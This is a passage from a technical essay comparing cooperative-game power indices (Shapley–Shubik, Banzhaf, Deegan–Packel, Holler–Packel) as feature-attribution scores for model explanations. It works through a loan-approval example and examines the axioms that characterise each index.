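When the lender approves the applicant, all 13 sufficient sets are present at once. Features don't form coalitions, so it makes no sense to ask which set formed or how likely it was to form. For the formulas to mean anything here, we need to replace the assumptions about voters, and some are easier to replace than others.

The bank could apply the equal-likelihood assumption by picking one of the five minimal sufficient sets at random and giving it to the applicant as the reason for approval. The applicant's chance of hearing about a condition would be its Holler–Packel count divided by five, which is 0.8 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.6 for each of the others. If the bank then mentioned only one condition, picked at random from that set, the chances would be the Deegan–Packel scores. A bank that preferred to give short reasons would need to weight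 the sets differently, which the family of indices that Packel and Deegan published in 1978 allows.

Equal division is also reasonable for features. Every member of ACD is indispensable to it, so nothing about that set favours one member over another. It is less clear that credit should be divided at all, because Coleman's objection to dividing spoils also applies to a guarantee. Holler's approach of giving each member a whole point describes the set more faithfully in this respect.

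But because each member gets a whole point, larger sets add more points to the total. Freixas and Pons show that Deegan and Packel's scheme produces the normalised Holler–Packel index if a coalition's chance of forming is proportional to its size. In the loan game, AB would then form with probability 2/15 and BCDE with probability 4/15. B's expected credit would be 2/15 × 1/2 + 4/15 × 1/4 = 2/15, which is its normalised Holler–Packel score. So normalising the counts gives the four-condition reason twice the weight of the two-condition one, which is hard to justify for explanations because people usually prefer the shorter reason.

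Free-riding has no counterpart among features. It could explain why C deserves no credit for ABC, but Banzhaf already gives C none. Leaving ABC out takes credit away from A and B, and neither is there by luck, since the guarantee fails if either is removed. Holler can reply that rational voters would not have formed ABC in the first place, but that argument does not apply to features, which do not choose the sets they belong to.

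A better argument for minimal sets is that the larger ones repeat them. ABC guarantees approval only because it contains AB, so an applicant given both explanations has heard the same reason twice. On this view, Holler–Packel counts distinct reasons, whereas Banzhaf counts the combinations of known facts in which one more fact would settle the decision. A user could sensibly want either count.

Holler also argues for his index from the view, held by some philosophers, that a cause is a *necessary element of a sufficient set* (NESS). He takes this to mean a set in which every element is necessary, that is, a minimal winning coalition, so he sees his index as a measure of causality. He reports that Braham and van Hees use a weaker test, which leads to the Banzhaf index. The phrase allows either reading, since B is a necessary element of ABC in the ordinary sense of the words even though C is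 not.

He also argues that his index uses all the information about a game, because the minimal winning coalitions determine the whole game. This argument supports the other indices equally well, since they can be computed from the same coalitions.

Haradau and Napel give the raw count a concrete meaning by proving that a player's Holler–Packel value is the number of minimal winning coalitions that disappear when that player leaves the game. In the loan example, the second applicant fails E and has only the reasons AB and ACD, three fewer than the first applicant, which matches E's count of 3. Likewise, failing A would leave only BCDE, a loss of four. This interpretation holds here because failing a condition can never help an applicant. In a model that is not monotone, changing a value could also create new reasons.

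### Games that only one set can win

The $1/|S|$ in the Deegan–Packel formula is the Shapley–Shubik index of each member of $S$ in the game where a coalition wins exactly when it contains all of $S$. If players arrive in random order, the coalition starts to win when the last member of $S$ arrives, and each member is equally likely to be last. In the same game, a member is critical when the other $|S|-1$ members are all in the coalition. This has probability $1/2^{|S|-1}$ for a uniformly random coalition, which is the member's Banzhaf index.

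| Game won only by sets containing | Shapley–Shubik, each member | Banzhaf, each member |
|---|---|---|
| AB | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| ACD | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| BCDE | 1/4 | 1/8 |

Deegan–Packel is therefore the average of these Shapley–Shubik scores over the minimal sufficient sets, with a score of zero for each set that does not contain the feature. For B, the five scores are 1/2, 0, 0, 0 and 1/4.

This average, the Deegan–Packel index, is the Shapley value of the game obtained by averaging the five single-set games, because the Shapley value of an average of games is the average of their Shapley values. In the averaged game, a coalition is worth the fraction of the five reasons it contains. AB is worth 1/5, ABCD is worth 2/5 because it contains both AB and ACD, and only the full set is worth 1. The loan game itself is a different game, and its Shapley–Shubik index gives B 0.20 instead of 0.15.

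If the features are added in the order A, B, C, D, E, then in the sufficiency game B gets all the credit for that order because adding it makes approval certain. In the reason-counting game, B gets 1/5 for completing AB, D gets 1/5 for completing ACD, and E gets 3/5 for completing the other three sets. Shapley–Shubik credits a feature for making approval certain, and Deegan–Packel also credits features that complete more minimal sufficient sets after that.

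### From one reason to a score for every feature

Researchers used minimal sufficient sets as explanations before anyone in the field scored features with them, but the trouble was that a single decision often has a great many. In *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay*, Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2020) trained a naive Bayes classifier, a simple model that combines the evidence from each feature as if the features were independent within each class, on each of 37 datasets. They listed the minimal sufficient sets for 94,174 cases, stopping at a million per case, and found an average of about 29,200 per case.

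One set is not enough even when the list is short. If the bank gives BCDE as its reason, that is true, but the applicant never learns about A, which belongs to all four of the other sets. As Biradar and colleagues point out, the applicant also can't tell whether a feature in the set matters more than one outside it. The bank could instead show the set that best fits some stated preference, but the applicant still wouldn't see the others.

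Marques-Silva and colleagues used full lists of the minimal sufficient sets for each case to count how often each feature appeared. They then used the most common features to check two popular explanation tools, Anchor and SHAP, on two datasets. Anchor returns a small set of features. If it returned four, they checked how many of these were among the four most common. For SHAP, they compared its top five features with the five most common. Both tools usually matched well, but in more than 2,000 cases Anchor's set included none of the most common features. Biradar and colleagues say that this work used the Holler–Packel index under the name "hit rate". More precisely, it ranked features by their Holler–Packel count, and a "hit" was a match with one of the top-ranked features.

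Work on causality also led to these indices. Datta, Sen and Zick had suggested in a 2016 appendix that Deegan–Packel might suit causal explanations better than the Shapley value, which their paper otherwise recommended. Biradar, Viswanathan and Zick (2021) followed this up in *Model Explanations via the Axiomatic Causal Lens*, applying both indices to minimal changing sets rather than minimal sufficient sets. The choice matters because B belongs to four of the loan applicant's seven minimal changing sets (AB, BCD, BCE and BDE), as many as A does, but to only two of the five minimal sufficient sets.

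Then two groups arrived at the same scores for minimal sufficient sets independently and at about the same time. Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2023), in *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation*, define the *formal feature attribution* of a feature as the proportion of minimal sufficient sets that contain it:

$$\mathrm{ffa}(i) = \frac{|M_i|}{|M|}.$$

They illustrate formal feature attribution with a small model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. For one person with a bachelor's degree, the model predicts a lower income, and this prediction has two minimal sufficient sets: education with working hours, and education with marital status. Neither set is a better explanation than the other. Formal feature attribution gives education 1 and the other two features 1/2 each. It gives nothing to the person's family relationship, which is irrelevant to the prediction, although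 SHAP and another scoring tool, LIME, both gave that feature a score.

These attributions don't sum to 1. Their total is the average size of a minimal sufficient set, which is 2 in the income example and 3 in the loan game. Yu and colleagues see a possible objection in the fact that size plays no part in an individual score. A feature that appears in many sets of two should arguably count for more than one that appears in equally many sets of ten. Their *weighted* version therefore gives each member of a set $1/|S|$ instead of 1:

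$$\mathrm{wffa}(i) = \frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{S \in M_i} \frac{1}{|S|}.$$

This is the Deegan–Packel formula, although the paper doesn't mention power indices. In its experiments, the two versions were almost identical after normalisation, so the main text gives only the unweighted one.

Biradar and colleagues made the connection in work posted later in 2023 and presented at the AAAI conference in 2024. They identified formal feature attribution with the Holler–Packel index and its weighted version with the Deegan–Packel index, and proved that each index is the only one satisfying a particular list of axioms. The unweighted version matches Holler–Packel up to a constant factor, since they define the Holler–Packel score as the plain count.

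In their own loan example, any of three sets is enough for approval: age and purpose together, credit score alone, or bank balance alone. They argue that credit score is more relevant than age because it suffices by itself, and that one explanation can't show this. But Holler–Packel doesn't show it either, because each of the four features belongs to exactly one minimal sufficient set, so all four get equal credit. Deegan–Packel does show it, giving 1/3 each to credit score and bank balance and 1/6 each to age and purpose.

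Formal feature attribution has since become a standard answer to the question of which explanation to show. *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (2026) calls it an "unbiased" measure of a feature's influence. That is too strong if it means that the score involves no choices. The score depends on the choices to count every minimal set once and to give each member a full point regardless of the set's size.

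Scores also lose some of the brevity that made minimal sufficient sets attractive. *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (2023) notes that, in practice, far more features have a non-zero attribution than appear in a single minimal set. In the loan game, all five conditions score above zero, whereas the shortest reason has two. A reader sees every condition that contributes, but has more to read and can no longer see which conditions work together.

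### Responsibility and Johnston's index

Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed in 2004 to grade a cause by how much else would have to change before it made the difference alone. Biradar and colleagues turned this *degree of responsibility* into a score for features. The *responsibility index* of a feature is one divided by the size of the smallest minimal sufficient set that contains it, or zero if there is no such set:

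$$\rho_i = \max_{S \in M_i} \frac{1}{|S|}.$$

In the loan game, A and B both score 1/2 because of AB, and C, D and E score 1/3. The number of sets a condition belongs to doesn't affect its score, so A gets no credit for its three other minimal sufficient sets. This index too depends on which list of sets is used. With minimal changing sets, all five conditions score 1/2, because A forms a pair with each of the others.

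Johnston's index, also from 1978, covers all the sufficient sets that have a critical member. Freixas and Pons describe it as Deegan and Packel's scheme extended to those sets. One point per set is split equally among the critical members, and the other members get nothing. In the loan game there are 12 such sets. A gets 7 points, B gets 2.25, and C, D and E get 0.92 each, largely because A is the only critical member in four of the sets.

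## The axioms that separate the four indices

The four indices give B four different scores for the applicant who meets all five loan conditions. The formulas show how each score is calculated but not which index to use. Game theorists usually compare indices through *axioms*, general properties that an index must have in every game. If only one index satisfies a list of axioms, the list *characterises* that index, and anyone who accepts the list must also accept the index.

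### What all four have in common

*Symmetry* requires interchangeable players to receive equal scores. Two players are interchangeable if they make the same difference to every coalition that contains neither of them, as any two of C, D and E do in the loan game. The *null player* axiom requires a score of zero for a player who is never critical, such as E when the applicant fails E.

All four indices satisfy both axioms. They also never give a relevant feature a score of zero, because such a feature belongs to a minimal sufficient set, and all four indices count that set. Létoffé and colleagues therefore require only that a score be zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant. This requirement doesn't rule out many scores; for example, the square of the Banzhaf index also satisfies it.

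### Transfer

Shapley's 1953 axioms were symmetry, the null player axiom, a total score equal to the worth of the full coalition, and *additivity*, which says that a player's score in the sum of two games is the sum of its scores in each. Additivity never applies if we only allow simple games, because adding two of them gives the full coalition a worth of 2, so the result isn't a simple game. Pradeep Dubey showed in *On the uniqueness of the Shapley value* (1975) that Shapley's axioms no longer single out one index on monotone simple games, but that replacing additivity with *transfer* restores uniqueness.

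Suppose a bank has two rules. One approves anyone with proof of identity (feature 1) and a payslip (feature 2). The other approves anyone with proof of identity and a tax return (feature 3). The bank can combine them by approving people who pass at least one rule, or only people who pass both. For an applicant with all three documents, the "either" rule has the minimal sufficient sets {1,2} and {1,3}, and the "both" rule has only {1,2,3}. If $v$ and $w$ are the games for the two original rules, $v \vee w$ is the game for "either" and $v \wedge w$ the game for "both". Transfer requires

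$$\varphi(v \vee w) + \varphi(v \wedge w) = \varphi(v) + \varphi(w).$$

| Score of feature 1 | {1,2} | {1,3} | Sum | Either | Both | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Shubik | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Banzhaf | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| Deegan–Packel | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 5/6 |
| Holler–Packel, normalised | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 5/6 |
| Holler–Packel, count | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

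Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf satisfy the transfer axiom in every game because both are weighted sums of the worths of coalitions, and for any coalition, the larger of its worths in two games plus the smaller equals the sum of the two. The other two indices fail the axiom because they depend on the list of minimal sufficient sets, and combining two games can produce a minimal set that was on neither list. For example, {1,2,3} is minimal under the "both" rule but appears on neither of the original lists.

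Abe (2026), in *Self-Duality and Transfer in Voting Games*, gives an equivalent version of the axiom that is easier to picture, taken from a later paper by Dubey and others. If the same sets become winning in two different games, the scores must change by the same amount in both. If {1,2} also becomes sufficient under the "both" rule, feature 1's Deegan–Packel score rises from 1/3 to 1/2. If {1,2} is instead added to the rule with {1,3}, the score stays at 1/2. The changes differ because {1,2} replaces {1,2,3} on the list of minimal sets in the first case but joins {1,3} in the second. Feature 1's Shapley–Shubik score rises by 1/6 in both cases, and its Banzhaf score by 1/4.

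Malawski calls the axiom mathematically convenient but without a natural interpretation. In *Shapley-Shubik and Banzhaf Indices Revisited*, Laruelle and Valenciano (2001) restated it more clearly, proposed a weaker substitute, and characterised the two indices with sets of axioms that differ in only one axiom.

### How the total picks the index

Transfer is powerful because it reduces every game to games with a single minimal winning coalition, as *Generalized roll-call model for the Shapley-Shubik index* (2016) points out. Take the loan game and write AB for a feature's score in the game that only sets containing A and B win, and likewise for other sets. Bringing in the five minimal sufficient sets one at a time, and using transfer at each step, gives the feature's score in the whole game:

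$$AB + ACD + ACE + ADE + BCDE - ABCD - ABCE - ABDE - 2\,ACDE + ABCDE.$$

The subtractions correct for overlaps, such as ABCD, which contains both AB and ACD. In a single-set game with a set of size $s$, each member scores $1/s$ on Shapley–Shubik and $1/2^{s-1}$ on Banzhaf. B's Shapley–Shubik score is therefore 1/2 + 1/4 − 3/4 + 1/5 = 0.20. Combining the same games gives B a Banzhaf score of 1/2 + 1/8 − 3/8 + 1/16 = 5/16.

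So an index that satisfies transfer is completely determined by its scores in the single-set games. The null player axiom gives zero to everyone outside the set, and symmetry gives all the members the same score. An axiom about the total then fixes that score. If the total must be 1, each member gets $1/s$, and Shapley–Shubik is the only possible index, a result known as Dubey's theorem.

Dubey and Shapley characterised Banzhaf in a similar way in *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index*. In their version, the players' scores must add up to the number of critical positions across all winning coalitions, divided by $2^{n-1}$. In a single-set game with $n$ players, each of the set's $s$ members is critical in $2^{n-s}$ coalitions, so each must score $1/2^{s-1}$.

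The normalised Banzhaf values also sum to 1, so by Dubey's theorem the index can't satisfy transfer. In the table above, feature 1 would get 3/5 and 1/3 for the two combined rules, which add up to 14/15, slightly less than 1.

These theorems tend to look more impressive than they are. The total required in the Banzhaf theorem is whatever the Banzhaf scores add up to, so someone not already interested in Banzhaf would have little reason to require it. Someone could want scores to total 1 before seeing any index, but that requirement is stronger than necessary to characterize Shapley–Shubik. Einy and Haimanko's *Characterization of the Shapley-Shubik Power Index Without the Efficiency Axiom* replaces it with the *gain-loss* axiom, under which one player's score can rise only if another's falls, and slightly strengthens the null player axiom. Banzhaf fails gain-loss. If a lender that required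 all three of an applicant's documents starts to accept any two, each document's Banzhaf index rises from 1/4 to 1/2, while Shapley–Shubik stays at 1/3 for each. Gain-loss still assumes that the features compete for credit.

The same index can follow from different lists of axioms. Haimanko (2025) derives Shapley–Shubik from three axioms in *On subgame consistency of the Shapley-Shubik power index*. The central one applies to only one suitable game on each set of players. It requires a player's score in that game to equal the average of its scores in the games that remain when one player is left out. In the loan game, leaving out each player in turn gives the games of five other applicants, each of whom fails one condition and still gets the loan. B scores zero for the applicant who fails B and 1/4 for each of the other four, so the average is 0.20. Since an index can follow from different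 lists, failing an axiom on one famous list isn't much of an argument against it unless the axiom is attractive by itself.

### Mergeability

For Deegan–Packel and Holler–Packel, the place of transfer goes to a rule about joining two lists of minimal sets. Two games are *mergeable* if no minimal winning coalition of either contains one of the other's. Nothing then drops off when we combine them with "either", and the new list is just the two old lists together. *Mergeability* requires the normalised scores in the combined game to be a weighted average of the scores in the two games:

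$$\varphi(v \vee w) = \frac{a\,\varphi(v) + b\,\varphi(w)}{a + b}.$$

For Deegan–Packel, $a$ and $b$ are the numbers of minimal winning coalitions in the two games. For Holler–Packel, they are the total sizes of those coalitions. Combined with symmetry, the null player axiom and the requirement that the index values sum to 1, the transfer axiom gives Shapley–Shubik, the first weighting gives Deegan–Packel and the second gives normalised Holler–Packel. *Mergeable weighted majority games and characterizations of some power indices* (Armijos-Toro, Alonso-Meijide and Mosquera, 2024) sets out these results side by side.

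Uniqueness follows because any simple game is a merger of single-set games. The three shared axioms fix every score in those games, and the weights determine how the scores combine. Suppose one rule has the minimal set {1,2} and another has {3,4,5}. Deegan–Packel weights them equally, so feature 1 gets 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 and feature 3 gets 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. Holler–Packel weights them 2 to 3, so both features get 1/5.

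The weights come from normalisation. Without it, both indices simply add raw scores when the lists merge. Their weights differ because Deegan–Packel divides by the number of sets, while Holler–Packel divides by their total size.

Mergeability also covers fewer cases than transfer, which applies to every pair of games. Mergeability does not apply when a lender that required {1,2,3} starts to accept {1,2}, because the old set contains the new one.

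### The raw scores and minimal monotonicity

In explainable AI, Biradar and colleagues characterised the raw versions instead. Their key axiom is *minimal monotonicity*. Let $M_i(x,f)$ be the minimal sufficient sets that contain feature $i$ when model $f$ decides case $x$. For any two models $f$ and $g$ and any cases $x$ and $y$, the axiom requires that

$$M_i(x,f) \subseteq M_i(y,g) \quad \text{implies} \quad \varphi_i(x,f) \le \varphi_i(y,g),$$

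with equal scores if the two lists are equal. In other words, a feature's score depends only on the minimal sufficient sets it belongs to, and gaining such sets never lowers it. Sets that don't contain the feature have no effect.

Biradar and colleagues prove that the Holler–Packel count is the only score that satisfies minimal monotonicity, symmetry and the null player axiom and whose total equals the summed sizes of the minimal sufficient sets. If the total must instead equal the *number* of minimal sufficient sets, the only such score is raw Deegan–Packel. In voting theory, *Characterizations of the Deegan–Packel and Johnston power indices* (2007) had already used a similar idea to derive Deegan–Packel from a monotonicity property. Biradar and colleagues describe the proof in their earlier paper on minimal changing sets as similar to that one.

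The proof works by shortening the list of sets. To find A's raw Deegan–Packel score in the loan game, we drop BCDE. A isn't in that set, so by minimal monotonicity A's score is the same in a model with only AB, ACD, ACE and ADE. The scores in that model must sum to 4. B is only in AB, so its score is the same as if AB were the only set. In that case A and B would split a total of 1 equally, so B scores 1/2.

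C is in ACD and ACE. In a model with just those two sets, the scores add up to 2. D and E are each in one set of three, so they score 1/3 each. A and C are interchangeable in this model and split the remaining 4/3 equally, so C scores 2/3. C has the same score in the four-set model, and the same steps give D and E 2/3 each. A gets the remainder, 4 − 1/2 − 3 × 2/3 = 3/2, which matches the formula. With the other total, 11, the same steps give A's Holler–Packel count, 11 − 1 − 3 × 2 = 4.

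This argument depends heavily on the total, which is the only thing that distinguishes Holler–Packel from Deegan–Packel. Biradar and colleagues concede that the Holler–Packel total is "a very specific value that is not intuitively obvious". The Deegan–Packel total is easier to defend because it amounts to one point of credit for each reason.

### What another reason does to a score

Two features are enough for minimal monotonicity to separate the four indices. Suppose one lender approves anyone with a good credit score (feature 1), and another approves anyone with a good credit score or a large bank balance (feature 2). For an applicant with both, the only minimal sufficient set at the first lender is {1}, and the minimal sufficient sets at the second are {1} and {2}.

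| Score of feature 1 | {1} | {1} and {2} |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Shubik | 1 | 1/2 |
| Banzhaf | 1 | 1/2 |
| Deegan–Packel, raw | 1 | 1 |
| Holler–Packel, count | 1 | 1 |
| Deegan–Packel and Holler–Packel, normalised | 1 | 1/2 |

Feature 1, the credit score, belongs to the same minimal sufficient set at both lenders, so minimal monotonicity requires an index to give it the same value at both. Only the raw Deegan–Packel and Holler–Packel indices do. Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf give it a lower value at the second lender because it makes no difference there once the bank balance is known. The normalised versions of Deegan–Packel and Holler–Packel fail because they divide the same raw value by a larger total. Formal feature attribution also drops from 1 to 1/2, so the theorem about the Holler–Packel count doesn't apply to it.

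The drawback of this insensitivity to other features is that a feature's score can rise when its power falls. Biradar and colleagues compare a model in which feature 1 settles the decision alone with one in which it also needs any one of features 2, 3 and 4. Feature 1 is less powerful in the second model, but its raw Deegan–Packel score rises from 1 to 3/2 and its Holler–Packel count from 1 to 3. Its Shapley–Shubik score falls from 1 to 3/4, and its Banzhaf score from 1 to 7/8.

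Biradar and colleagues trace the problem to counting only minimal sets. Their alternative, *quasi-minimal monotonicity*, requires that a feature's score never fall when the collection of all sets in which it is critical grows. Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf satisfy this axiom. It is the simple-game version of an axiom that H. Peyton Young used in 1985 to characterise the Shapley value on games with arbitrary worths. Biradar and colleagues know of no such theorem for simple games alone.

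Even so, they conclude that minimal monotonicity is the better property for comparing models. In their example, an applicant is refused a loan, and the minimal changing sets for the refusal pair age with purpose, age with credit score, age with bank balance, and bank balance with credit score. A second lender has fewer approval rules, and only the pairs of age with purpose and age with credit score remain. Age now belongs to two minimal changing sets instead of three, so its Holler–Packel count falls, but its Shapley–Shubik index rises from 0.417 to 0.667, which they consider a fault.

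I don't think the example supports them.

At the first lender, the applicant could get the loan without any change in age, by having a better credit score and a larger balance. At the second, every minimal changing set includes age, so no improvement in the other features is enough on its own. It is therefore reasonable for age to have a higher index value at the second lender. Its Banzhaf value also rises, from 0.625 to 0.75. The paper's table shows a fall to 0.375 only because it counts sets of the three relevant features but still uses the divisor for four.

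### Why the scores can't always sum to 1

Biradar and colleagues also prove that no score can satisfy minimal monotonicity, symmetry and the null player axiom while always totalling 1. The two lenders above show why. When {1} is the only minimal set, every other feature scores zero, so feature 1 must score 1. Under minimal monotonicity, feature 1 keeps that score when {2} is added as a second minimal set. By the same argument, feature 2 scores 1, so the total is 2.

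Their own proof uses {1,2} and {3,4}, but the idea is the same. They call the result somewhat surprising, though it seems natural after the lender example. When a model gains an independent reason, either the old reasons lose credit or the total goes up. The earlier paper by Biradar and colleagues extends the result to totals that depend only on the number of features. (A total of zero is the trivial exception, since a score of zero for everything satisfies all the axioms.)

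The result also shows that Shapley–Shubik falls outside Biradar and colleagues' framework because it violates minimal monotonicity. They exclude it on the grounds that computing it requires sets other than the minimal ones. But the minimal sufficient sets determine all the others, so Shapley–Shubik is a function of the minimal sets, like the other indices here.

### Misleading entries in a published comparison

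Létoffé and colleagues published a table showing which properties each feature score satisfies. Three of its columns seem to contradict the results above.

The table lists Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf as satisfying "minimal monotonicity". The property with that name in their paper compares two features in the *same* model and case. It requires that $i$ not score higher than $j$ if every minimal sufficient set containing $i$ also contains $j$. All four indices satisfy this. For Deegan–Packel and Holler–Packel, it follows immediately. For the other two, suppose $i$ is critical in a sufficient set $S$. Then every minimal sufficient set inside $S$ contains $i$, and therefore $j$, so $j$ is also critical in $S$. Normalising doesn't change the result, because it divides both scores by the same number.

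The table also lists Deegan–Packel and Holler–Packel as failing symmetry and satisfying additivity. Létoffé and colleagues write each index as a template with two inputs, a value function that assigns a worth to each set and a list of minimal sufficient sets taken from the model. Their properties allow the value function to change while the list stays fixed.

Their counterexample to symmetry has two yes-or-no features and a model that returns feature 1, so the only minimal sufficient set is {1}. They then use a different value function, which gives a set the value 1 if adding any missing feature would make it sufficient. {1} and {2} both have value 1, so the two features count as symmetric. But {1} is still the only minimal sufficient set, so feature 1 gets all the credit. The two features aren't interchangeable in the sufficiency game itself, so symmetry isn't violated there. Whenever two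 features are interchangeable in that game, swapping them leaves the list of minimal sufficient sets unchanged, so their scores are equal.

Additivity holds in the table for a similar reason. With the list fixed, the formulas are linear in the value function. In an ordinary comparison of two simple games, the list changes along with the worths, and transfer, the version of additivity for simple games, fails, as in the example of the bank's two rules. Both entries are correct under the paper's definitions, but they don't describe how the indices behave on sufficiency games.

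### Scoring the sets that can change the decision

We could build the game from changing sets instead of sufficient sets, so that a set of features wins if changing those features can alter the decision. Létoffé and colleagues ask whether an index gives the same scores in both games. This matters in practice because minimal changing sets can be easier to list than minimal sufficient sets.

Their example is the model $x_1 \wedge (x_2 \vee (x_3 \wedge x_4))$. It could represent a lender who requires proof of identity ($x_1$) and either collateral ($x_2$) or a steady job ($x_3$) with a guarantor ($x_4$). For an applicant who has all four, the minimal sufficient sets are {1,2} and {1,3,4}, and the minimal changing sets are {1}, {2,3} and {2,4}. Each Holler–Packel score below is the share of sets on the given list that contain the feature.

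| Index | Sets used | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ and $x_4$, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Shubik | sufficient | 7/12 | 1/4 | 1/12 |
| | changing | 7/12 | 1/4 | 1/12 |
| Banzhaf | sufficient | 5/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| | changing | 5/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| Deegan–Packel | sufficient | 5/12 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| | changing | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Holler–Packel | sufficient | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| | changing | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

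With changing sets, Holler–Packel ranks collateral above proof of identity, although nobody gets a loan without proof of identity. Deegan–Packel ties them. Proof of identity can change the decision by itself, so no larger minimal changing set can contain it, and it appears in only one. Collateral has to be combined with one of two other features to change the decision, so it appears in two.

Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf each give a feature the same score in both games of every such pair. A set is sufficient exactly when the features outside it can't change the decision. So if $i$ is critical in a sufficient set $S$, it is also critical in the changing set made up of $i$ and everything outside $S$. For example, $x_1$ is critical in the sufficient set {1,2} and in the changing set {1,3,4}. This correspondence matches each critical position in one game with exactly one in the other, and a set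 of size $s$ with a set of size $n-s+1$. Shapley–Shubik gives both sizes the same weight, and Banzhaf gives every set the same weight.

Voting theorists call this property *self-duality*. Abe proves that it can partly replace the transfer axiom. Self-duality, symmetry, the null player axiom and a total of 1 characterise Shapley–Shubik even if we require transfer only between games without a *veto player* (a player who belongs to every winning coalition).

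In the lender example, proof of identity is a veto player because every sufficient set includes it. In the game of changing sets, {2,3} wins without it, and no player has a veto. Abe shows that whenever a simple game has a veto player, its game of changing sets has none, unless a single player decides everything. Self-duality therefore extends transfer to the games that the weaker axiom leaves out, and the null player axiom and the total determine the scores in the exceptions. Self-duality can't replace transfer completely, though. Abe constructs a score that satisfies everything on the list except the restricted form of transfer and differs from Shapley–Shubik.

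### Which axioms an explanation should obey

Every row of the table below satisfies symmetry, the null player axiom and the within-model monotonicity of Létoffé and colleagues.

| Index | Transfer | Total | Mergeability | Minimal monotonicity across models | Same scores from changing sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Shubik | yes | 1 | no | no | yes |
| Banzhaf, raw | yes | critical positions divided by $2^{n-1}$ | no | no | yes |
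| Banzhaf, normalised | no | 1 | no | no | yes |
| Deegan–Packel, raw | no | number of minimal sufficient sets | scores add | yes | no |
| Deegan–Packel, normalised | no | 1 | weighted by number of sets | no | no |
| Holler–Packel, count | no | summed sizes of those sets | scores add | yes | no |
| Holler–Packel, normalised | no | 1 | weighted by summed sizes | no | no |

The null player axiom, which gives a score of zero to any feature that is never critical, is the best justified of the axioms. Such a feature has no part in guaranteeing the decision, so a positive score would lead an applicant or an auditor to examine the wrong feature.

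Symmetry is nearly as safe a requirement if the aim is to describe the model. Naudot and colleagues explain it as judging a feature only by its contribution and ignoring its label. But people sometimes know things about features that the game leaves out. If a higher salary leads to a larger bank balance, we may want to credit the salary more even though the model treats the two identically, and some researchers have modified the Shapley value to favour causes over their effects. Naudot and colleagues also list the Owen value, a relative of the Shapley value for features in predefined groups, as failing symmetry. Dropping the axiom makes sense in such cases, as long as the reader knows that the scores no longer describe the model alone.

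Making the features' shares add up to 1 is mostly a matter of presentation. It makes a chart easy to read, but in the two-lender example it forces the credit score's share down to 1/2 when a second route to approval opens up. Whether this means the credit score matters half as much depends on what the reader wants to know, because a good score still guarantees approval by itself but is no longer necessary for it.

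Minimal monotonicity can't settle the matter either, because of this ambiguity. It suits someone who wants to know which reasons a feature takes part in, since new reasons elsewhere don't affect the old ones, but not someone who wants to know how much depends on the feature, since a feature makes less difference when others can replace it. Supporters of either reading can find an axiom that excludes the other.

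Malawski's complaint about transfer is less serious for features than for voters. When a lender relaxes a rule, transfer means that the change in scores depends only on which sets of facts have become sufficient, so an auditor can work out the effect without knowing the rest of the rule. But anyone who counts distinct reasons has to reject transfer, because it matters to them whether {1,2} replaces a longer reason or adds a new one. Mergeability is the natural axiom for them, but they must still decide whether a longer reason should carry more weight. Equal weight seems easier to justify, which favours Deegan–Packel.

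Self-duality is harder to judge. There is no obvious reason for "Why?" and "Why not?" to have the same answer, and an index that isn't self-dual is still usable if the scores are labelled with the list they come from. The Holler–Packel ranking of collateral above proof of identity is hard to accept even without comparing it with the scores from sufficient sets, because changing only the proof of identity is enough to lose the loan, while changing only the collateral is not.

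## Cases in which the indices rank features differently

In the loan example, condition B is worth 20 points and condition C is worth 15. Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf score B above C, but Deegan–Packel and Holler–Packel score C above B. The latter two indices, which are based on minimal sufficient sets, lack *local monotonicity*, the property that a player with more weight in a weighted vote never scores less than a player with less weight.

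The minimal sufficient set BCDE contains both B and C, so the problem must come from the sets that contain only one of them: AB for B, and ACD and ACE for C. Replacing C with B in ACD and ACE gives ABD and ABE, which are sufficient but not minimal because A and B are enough. C therefore gets credit for two sets where B gets credit for one. Deegan–Packel gives each member of a shorter set more credit, but C still gets two thirds of a point from its two sets, while B gets half a point from AB. Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik avoid the problem because they also count ABD and ABE, in which B is critical.

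The failure also occurs when the lender changes the rule. If B drops from 20 points to 15 and everything else stays the same, AB no longer guarantees approval, and the minimal sufficient sets are BCDE and the six sets that combine A with two other conditions.

| Score of B | B worth 20 points | B worth 15 points |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Shubik | 0.200 | 0.150 |
| Banzhaf | 0.313 | 0.250 |
| Deegan–Packel | 0.150 | 0.179 |
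| Holler–Packel, normalised | 0.133 | 0.182 |

### Does this disqualify an index?

Felsenthal and Machover call any index that fails local monotonicity "pathological" and unfit to measure voting power. According to *Representation-Compatible Power Indices* (2015), most researchers expect an index to satisfy at least local monotonicity. Machover accepts that if the story behind an index were convincing enough, people would have to accept its odd results and work out why their intuition was wrong, but he doesn't think Holler's story about public goods is anywhere near convincing enough.

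Holler and Napel defend the index in *Monotonicity of Power and Power Measures* (2004) by arguing that power depends on much more than weights. A party in the middle of the political spectrum can be pivotal more often than a slightly larger party at the edge, and they think a good index should be able to show this. Their earlier paper, *Local Monotonicity of Power* (2003), argues that only an index that can show such reversals can help someone design a voting system without them. Kurz is partly persuaded, but says he has seen no convincing explanation of what the reversals detect.

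For the loan rule, at least, B's lower score is a result of its strength. B is strong enough that A needs no third condition beside it, so one reason replaces what could have been several. The index reflects this real fact about the rule, but it does so by lowering B's score.

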